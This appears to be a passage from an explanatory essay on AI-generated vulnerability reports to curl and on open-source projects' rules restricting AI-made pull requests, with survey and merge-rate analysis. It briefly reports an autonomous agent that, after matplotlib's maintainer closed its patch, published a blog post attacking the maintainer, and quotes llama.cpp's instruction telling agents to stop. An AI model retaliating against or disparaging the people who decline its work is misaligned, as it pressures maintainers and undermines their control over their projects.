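The one that was completely wrong suggested replacing correct code with a version that contained the vulnerability the scanner was warning about. A maintainer who trusted the scanner and made the change would have introduced that vulnerability into curl.

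Still, 41 of the 45 claims (91%) identified something that needed fixing. Stenberg concluded that the reports were high quality but "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities. Other AI tools had made the same mistake. In May, a scan with Anthropic's Mythos model had listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The team accepted one and classed another as an ordinary bug. The other three described behaviour that curl's documentation already explained.

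The 11.1% was below the average for reports in 2026, but the team had also become stricter. It had raised its requirements for LOW severity and now treated more of the far-fetched problems as ordinary bugs. Many AI-generated reports depended on strange combinations of options that no real program was likely to use. Publishing a CVE for one of these creates work for curl and everyone who has to respond to it, with almost no benefit to users. Stenberg therefore wanted to reject more of them, but he couldn't dismiss all LOW vulnerabilities, because reporters can appeal to the CVE programme, which may then assign a CVE number itself.

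A small change in the standard would be enough to explain the lower rate. If the team had accepted two of the 36 ordinary bugs as LOW vulnerabilities, the confirmation rate would have been 15.6%, the same as in the spring. Stenberg doesn't say how many would have passed under the old standard. Even with a fixed standard, a batch of 45 is too small to show that the scanner was worse than other sources, because the 95% confidence interval for 5 out of 45 runs from about 5% to 24%.

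The distinction between a vulnerability and a bug was unclear even before the team adopted a stricter definition of a vulnerability. In April, Stenberg confirmed a seventh vulnerability for the coming release, then changed his mind and called it "just a bug", though neither the code nor the report had changed. In the merge formula, a stricter definition lowers q, the share of submissions that deserve acceptance, even if the submissions stay the same. The curl team adopted its stricter definition partly because it was receiving so many reports, so volume could lower the confirmation rate even if the team judged every report carefully.

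The confirmation rate also gives every vulnerability the same weight. OSS Scanner had also found the HIGH flaw fixed in October, which Luna Tong, an Anthropic employee, reported on 15 September, before curl joined the service. The flaw could let a malicious server run its own code on the computer of someone uploading a file, although the team thought a successful attack would be extremely difficult. The report led curl to bring its release forward by two weeks, but it would count the same in a confirmation rate as any of the five LOW vulnerabilities in November.

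The maintainers still had work to do on the November batch after reaching their verdicts. The scanner had supplied patches for several of the problems, but people usually had to read a long report and write the fix themselves. Eleven of the bugs were still unfixed when Stenberg published his account. No user had ever complained about problems like these, and he wrote that curl might reconsider taking part if future batches were just as trivial.

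## How open-source projects restrict AI-made contributions

curl's flood arrived as vulnerability reports, but most other projects receive theirs as pull requests, and many have written rules about which ones they will accept. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, looked for such rules in the 2,000 most popular active repositories on GitHub and found them in 245. They added the policies of 36 well-known projects and organisations, such as the Linux kernel, and classified all 281 by hand.

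Most of the policies (83.3%) permit or encourage AI-written code, while 42 (14.9%) forbid it. Even if all 42 came from the 2,000 popular repositories, only about 2% of those repositories would have a written ban. But permission usually has conditions. About two-thirds of the policies require human involvement, such as reviewing, understanding or testing the code, and 48.8% require contributors to disclose AI use. Of the 92 policy files devoted entirely to AI, 84 date from 2026.

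A rule can control the tool, the person submitting the change, the number of submissions, or what the submitter must disclose and take responsibility for. Many projects combine several of these four kinds of rule. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) divides the responses of 67 prominent projects into 12 strategies, but the four kinds are enough to work out how a rule affects a merge rate.

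### Bans on AI-written code

The operating system NetBSD treats code from a language model as "tainted" because of licensing and other concerns, according to Hackaday's *Godot's New Contributing Policy Adds Barriers For AI Slop*. A ban on these grounds applies even to correct code. The programming language Zig accepts no AI-generated code or prose, and the video downloader yt-dlp forbids using AI for any contribution. Hora and colleagues found 15 policies this strict.

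Some projects allow AI tools but refuse changes from autonomous agents, which work without a person supervising each step. The policy of llama.cpp, a program for running language models, includes an instruction for these agents to stop and remove the project from their list of targets. The instruction works only if an agent reads and obeys it.

Other bans cover particular tasks. Among the policy changes that Hora and colleagues recorded, two banned AI from easy issues that come with instructions, presumably to leave them for people who are learning. The plotting library matplotlib also reserves some issues for people. Danjou reports in *GitHub Is Thinking About Killing Pull Requests* that its maintainer closed an agent's performance patch for that reason, and that the agent then published a blog post calling the maintainer insecure and territorial.

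### Limits on people and numbers

The Ghostty terminal project lets contributors use AI, but those who submit bad work made with it go on a public "denouncement list" that blocks all their future contributions. Other projects may use the list too.

In January 2026, the drawing tool tldraw stopped accepting pull requests from outsiders. Its creator, Steve Ruiz, asked why he would want someone else to write the code if writing it was now the easy part. RedMonk reports that he had contributed to the problem himself by using AI to write poor issue descriptions, which contributors then gave to their own AI tools to turn into pull requests.

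GitHub has since built restrictions like these into the site. In February 2026, it began letting projects turn off pull requests or accept them only from collaborators. In June, it added a limit on how many pull requests a person without write access can have open. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) lists such a limit as one of the responses. Danjou calls the February settings "a retreat" for a site based on the idea that anyone can contribute.

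PocketBase, a database program, now accepts pull requests only from existing collaborators, citing "recent LLM spam". It asks everyone else to open an issue that links to their own copy of the code. Kilo Code, a coding agent, has a limit of three open pull requests, especially for new contributors.

### Disclosure and responsibility

Mesa, a graphics driver project, requires people to understand the code they submit. The Linux kernel has a similar rule, and for several months it also asked contributors to label AI-assisted work. The label has changed so often that accounts of it quickly go out of date.

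The Linux kernel's first document on AI assistants shipped with version 7.0, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached*. Contributors were supposed to add an "Assisted-by" line naming the AI tool and model version. On 2 July 2026, the developer Jeff Layton proposed dropping this requirement, in a message that Pinchart (2026) quotes. Layton argued that not everyone followed it, that it gave AI companies free advertising, and that nobody had explained why the kernel project was collecting the information.

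Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, wanted to keep the label on AI-assisted patches because he could see from it that a patch needed a different kind of review. Three weeks later, Corbet (2026) posted a compromise by Christian Brauner that shortened the label to "Assisted-by: LLM". Corbet mentioned that at least one maintainer was removing the labels before applying patches.

On 7 September, the Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* contained the shortened label. By 5 November, the document had no section on attribution, although it still pointed to separate guidelines on AI-generated content. The rule about responsibility has outlasted that section. A person must review all AI-generated code, take full responsibility for it and add the "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies that they may legally contribute it. AI agents may not add that line.

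### Godot's 2026 policy

Godot, a free game engine, announced stricter contribution rules on 30 June 2026 (date from Creative Bloq). The statement, Godot (2026), *contribution policy 2026*, attributes only part of the review backlog to AI. Godot already had too few qualified reviewers, and its number of open pull requests had become a meme in the community. AI then made pull requests easier to write, so more arrived, but each one took as much work to review as before.

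Godot also describes a loss of morale. Reviewing is tedious, but volunteers find it rewarding when their comments teach someone who may later become a maintainer. If their comments go to a machine, it is harder for them to justify giving up their free time. The policy adds that language models "can't learn from specific feedback". This is slightly too strong, since a project can write its feedback into an instruction file for agents, though doing so wouldn't give Godot another maintainer.

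The third concern is responsibility. Godot's maintainers want every change to come from a human who can fix it later, and they don't trust heavy users of AI to understand their code well enough to fix it.

The first new rule applies whether or not the contributor used AI. Anyone with three or fewer merged pull requests needs explicit permission from maintainers before submitting a new feature or a significant refactoring. They can still fix bugs and improve documentation, which Godot sees as a way to learn the code and build trust.

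The statement also announced these rules on AI:

- Contributors may not use autonomous agents or "vibe coding", in which a person lets AI produce the code without working through it themselves. Godot already banned people automatically for this.
- They may not use AI to write substantial pieces of code. They may use it for menial work such as code completion, but must disclose any AI help in writing code.
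- They may not use AI-generated text when talking to other people, though they may machine-translate something they wrote themselves.
- A human must review and approve every pull request before it is merged.

In the forum thread *AI generated content in the Godot Game Engine codebase*, a Godot maintainer described an earlier rule that already banned fully AI-generated content and required disclosure of any AI assistance. He also worried about adding code that might not be copyrightable.

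The policy has to define "substantial". According to Hora and colleagues, Godot considers the amount and complexity of the code, the contributor's experience with the project, the part of the engine affected and the risk of merging the change. It treats changes under 15 lines as trivial unless someone shows otherwise. A line count is easy to apply but a poor guide to risk. The hypothetical retry change, which could have charged customers twice, added only 11 lines.

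### What maintainers say they receive

The Linux Foundation's October 2026 survey asked 234 open-source contributors and maintainers about AI. Respondents estimated that about a quarter of incoming pull requests were low-quality or AI-generated, according to Help Net Security's *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*. In projects with more than 50 contributors, the estimate was close to a third.

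The category "low-quality or AI-generated" counts a sound change written with AI the same as a bad one written by hand. The figures are also estimates from memory, and people fed up with AI submissions may be more likely to answer a survey about them. The figures are therefore better evidence of how maintainers see their queues than of how many changes are faulty.

Larger projects reported the fastest growth in submissions and the most complaints about slow reviews, even though they have more people to share the work. Their maintainers worried most about burnout, while maintainers of smaller projects worried most about code quality.

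About a third of projects had a formal policy that allowed AI-assisted contributions, and one in ten banned them. Among projects with either policy, roughly three-quarters allowed AI, close to the 83.3% that Hora and colleagues found. About a quarter of projects had no check on AI-assisted code. Three in four maintainers used AI tools to help vet submissions.

Six in ten developers said they read AI-generated code line by line and tested it fully before submitting it. This is hard to reconcile with the maintainers' estimates, unless the careless submissions come from a minority who send many or who didn't answer the survey. About one in five contributors never mentioned their AI use.

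### Pull requests flagged as slop

Raskin and colleagues counted the pull requests that maintainers had explicitly called slop. They searched 10,000 popular, mature repositories for pull requests with terms such as "slop" and "ai spam" in their titles or labels. After removing 173 false matches by hand, they were left with 1,786 pull requests from 1,074 contributors, opened between July 2024 and July 2026.

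Only 76 of the repositories had any such pull requests. Hugging Face's transformers, a library of AI models, had 454, and click, a Python library for command-line programs, had 291. Together, these two accounted for about 42% of the total. The monthly count rose from 13 in September 2025 to 342 in May 2026 and was still 335 in July. Some of this growth may come from the word "slop" becoming popular.

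Projects merged 11 of the 1,786 pull requests (0.6%), and half of the unmerged ones were closed within about six and a half hours. They weren't unusually large. The median pull request had one commit and changed two files, the same as in a study from before AI coding tools. Projects in that study merged 84.7% of pull requests.

Contributors disclosed AI use at the start in 13.9% of cases, and in another 1.6% after a maintainer asked. These figures probably understate the disclosure rate for AI-assisted work in general, because maintainers may be more likely to flag a pull request as slop when they suspect its author of hiding something.

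The table shows the most common reasons maintainers gave, along with two that are easy to check. A pull request can have several.

| Maintainers' reason | All projects | Without transformers and click |
|---|---|---|
| None given | 439 | 100 |
| Broke the project's AI policy | 141 | 90 |
| Made no sense to the maintainer | 122 | 99 |
| Looked AI-generated | 117 | 79 |
| Pointless change | 92 | 73 |
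| Broke other contribution rules | 88 | 87 |
| Author's profile | 82 | 68 |
| Duplicate of another pull request | 76 | 48 |
| Too little evidence of testing | 67 | 64 |
| Incorrect fix | 64 | 56 |
| Failed to build | 42 | 40 |

Raskin and colleagues write that most of the pull requests had no stated reason, but the 439 without one are only about a quarter of the total. The true number could be higher, because the entries in their full table, including those for bots, add up to less than the number of pull requests. Most of the unexplained cases came from the transformers and click projects.

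They suggest that tired maintainers may stop explaining their decisions. This is plausible, but a maintainer may also have a policy of not replying or have discussed the case in private.

### Why the label can't prove the code was bad

Citing the 0.6% merge rate as evidence that these changes were bad would be circular, because a maintainer who calls a pull request slop has usually already decided against merging it, and often applies the label when closing it. If a maintainer closed twenty pull requests unread and labelled them slop, the merge rate for slop would be 0% even if ten of them were good.

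Some reasons for rejecting a change provide independent evidence, because another person can check whether the change fails to build or duplicates an earlier one. But "looked AI-generated" is a guess about who wrote the code, and breaking an AI policy shows only that the project had a rule, so neither is evidence of a bug.

Only 4.1% of the contributors protested. Raskin and colleagues treat this as partial reassurance that maintainers were labelling the right changes. The low rate isn't very reassuring, because someone who sends dozens of pull requests may not read the replies, and a newcomer may feel embarrassed and leave without protesting.

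To test these judgments independently, researchers could remove the labels, mix flagged pull requests with unflagged ones from the same projects, and ask other maintainers to judge the code. Until someone does this, the study is good evidence of what maintainers refuse and how quickly, but not of how often they are right. We also can't use it to estimate how common slop is, because many maintainers close such changes without using the word.

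### What the rules do to merge rates

A restriction can raise or lower the merge rate depending on when the project enforces it. Suppose a project receives 100 agent-authored pull requests from collaborators and 100 from outsiders, and would normally merge 80 of the collaborators' and 30 of the outsiders', a merge rate of 55%. If the project accepts changes only from collaborators, the rate rises to 80% when outsiders can't open pull requests at all, but falls to 40% when they can open them and the project closes them unmerged.

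| How the project enforces the rule | Pull requests on record | Merged | Merge rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 200 | 110 | 55% |
| Maintainers close outsiders' pull requests unread | 200 | 80 | 40% |
| GitHub stops outsiders from opening them | 100 | 80 | 80% |

The project merges the same 80 changes under either form of the rule, but its merge rate is 40% under one and 80% under the other. GitHub's February settings would therefore tend to raise an agent's merge rate at projects that had been closing outsiders' pull requests by hand. A project that turns off pull requests no longer appears in the data.

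A ban on AI-written code has the same effect as the second row of the table, but only for changes that maintainers recognise as AI-made. A partial ban such as Godot's makes the merge rate depend on the size of the change and the contributor's history. Reserving easy issues for people leaves agents with harder tasks, which lowers the share of their changes that are acceptable.

Accepting contributions only from trusted people raises the merge rate because of who is submitting. Trusted contributors know what the project wants and are more likely to discard an agent's bad attempts before anyone else sees them, so the submissions may be better even though the agent is no better. Conversely, popularity with beginners lowers an agent's merge rate. Raskin and colleagues cite a study of 294 repositories by Afroz and colleagues, in which merge rates fell in 2025 and those of one-time contributors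 fell relative to everyone else's.

The effect of a limit on open pull requests is harder to predict. People who can have only three open at once may submit only their best work, which would raise the merge rate. They may also close their own stalled pull requests to make room for new ones, which would add to the unmerged total.

Disclosure rules affect comparisons between agents and people because undisclosed AI work is counted as human. Suppose that people write 1,000 changes without AI and projects merge 740 of them (74%), while agents write 400 and projects merge 200 (50%). Only 100 of the agents' changes are disclosed, all by careful contributors. Projects merge 74 of these and 126 of the 300 undisclosed ones. A researcher would then calculate a merge rate of 74% for agents and about 67% for humans, although the true human rate is 24 points higher than the agents'.

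In the study of infrastructure changes, however, leaving out undisclosed agent pull requests made agents look worse, because those pull requests had a higher raw merge rate than disclosed ones.

Some projects' rules make agents' work harder to find. Under the policy of the Python library Requests, contributors who used AI must remove the co-author tags that coding agents add. AIDev used such a tag to find Claude Code's work, so a dataset built the same way would count contributors who follow this policy as human authors. Counting "Assisted-by" lines in the Linux kernel could also show an apparent fall in AI use after the request for those lines was removed from the document.

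These distortions were probably small in the 2025 data, when very few repositories had policies on agents. They matter more now that many projects have adopted rules. If an agent's merge rate falls between 2025 and 2026, the agent may have got worse, or the projects where people use it may have started to refuse AI-made contributions.

### Volunteers' time, newcomers and good changes

The strongest argument for restrictions is that reviewing bad submissions can take more time than the good ones save. Danjou quotes an estimate by Xavier Portilla Edo, an infrastructure engineer, that one in ten AI-generated pull requests is legitimate. If each takes 30 minutes to review, maintainers spend five hours for every good change. This saves time only if they would have needed more than five hours to produce the change themselves, and with their own AI tools they often wouldn't.

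The one-in-ten figure is one person's estimate, and the conclusion depends on it. If half of the submissions were good, maintainers would spend only an hour on review for each good change. They can also reject many bad changes in less than 30 minutes. Still, they don't owe strangers that hour, because an open-source licence lets people copy and change the code but doesn't entitle them to a review.

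Restrictions also exclude correct work, sometimes deliberately. In *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV*, Neil (2026), a maintainer, describes three AI-made pull requests that corrected spelling and grammar in code comments. The changes were "harmless and correct", but he closed all three without comment. He suspected the contributor wanted to improve their GitHub profile, and he didn't want to encourage busywork that takes up maintainers' time. He admits this may have been unreasonable.

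Very little was lost in that case, because the program would have worked the same either way. More is lost when an outsider has fixed a real bug. Hackaday points out that under invitation-only access, a user with no connection to a project can no longer contribute such a fix. PocketBase lets that user open an issue with a link to the fix, so the maintainers can still learn about it. They still have to read the issues, so this saves time only if fewer people submit fixes or the issues are quicker to assess.

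These rules also burden newcomers. The project behind the type checker Mypy closes pull requests from new contributors that are mostly AI-generated with little human input. At transformers, a bot flags accounts for being new or for copying unusually many repositories within a day. These may be useful signs of spam, but students making their first contribution often have new accounts too.

Godot replies that its rules protect newcomers, because reviewers who aren't overloaded with AI submissions have more time to teach. The Linux Foundation survey partly supports this. Most maintainers agreed that AI makes it easier for newcomers to get involved, but more said new contributors needed extra mentoring than said they needed less. Letting newcomers start with bug fixes seems much fairer than closing the project to them, but their first few changes still have to get through the same crowded queue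 before they can freely propose a feature.

A ban also risks punishing honesty, because it is easiest to enforce against people who admit to using AI, while those who hide it may get through. Deno, a system for running JavaScript programs, tries to avoid this by promising not to penalize AI use but rejecting pull requests suspected of hiding it. Blender's draft *AI Contributions Policy Proposal* would also let reviewers act on a strong suspicion that someone had broken the rules. Both approaches encourage disclosure, but a reviewer who guesses wrong could turn away someone who didn't use AI.

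Hora and colleagues warn that these measures may discourage legitimate contributors, and that it is unclear whether projects can sustain them. Godot aims to train future maintainers, and it could test whether its policy helps by comparing how many first-time contributors from before and after the change were still contributing a year later.
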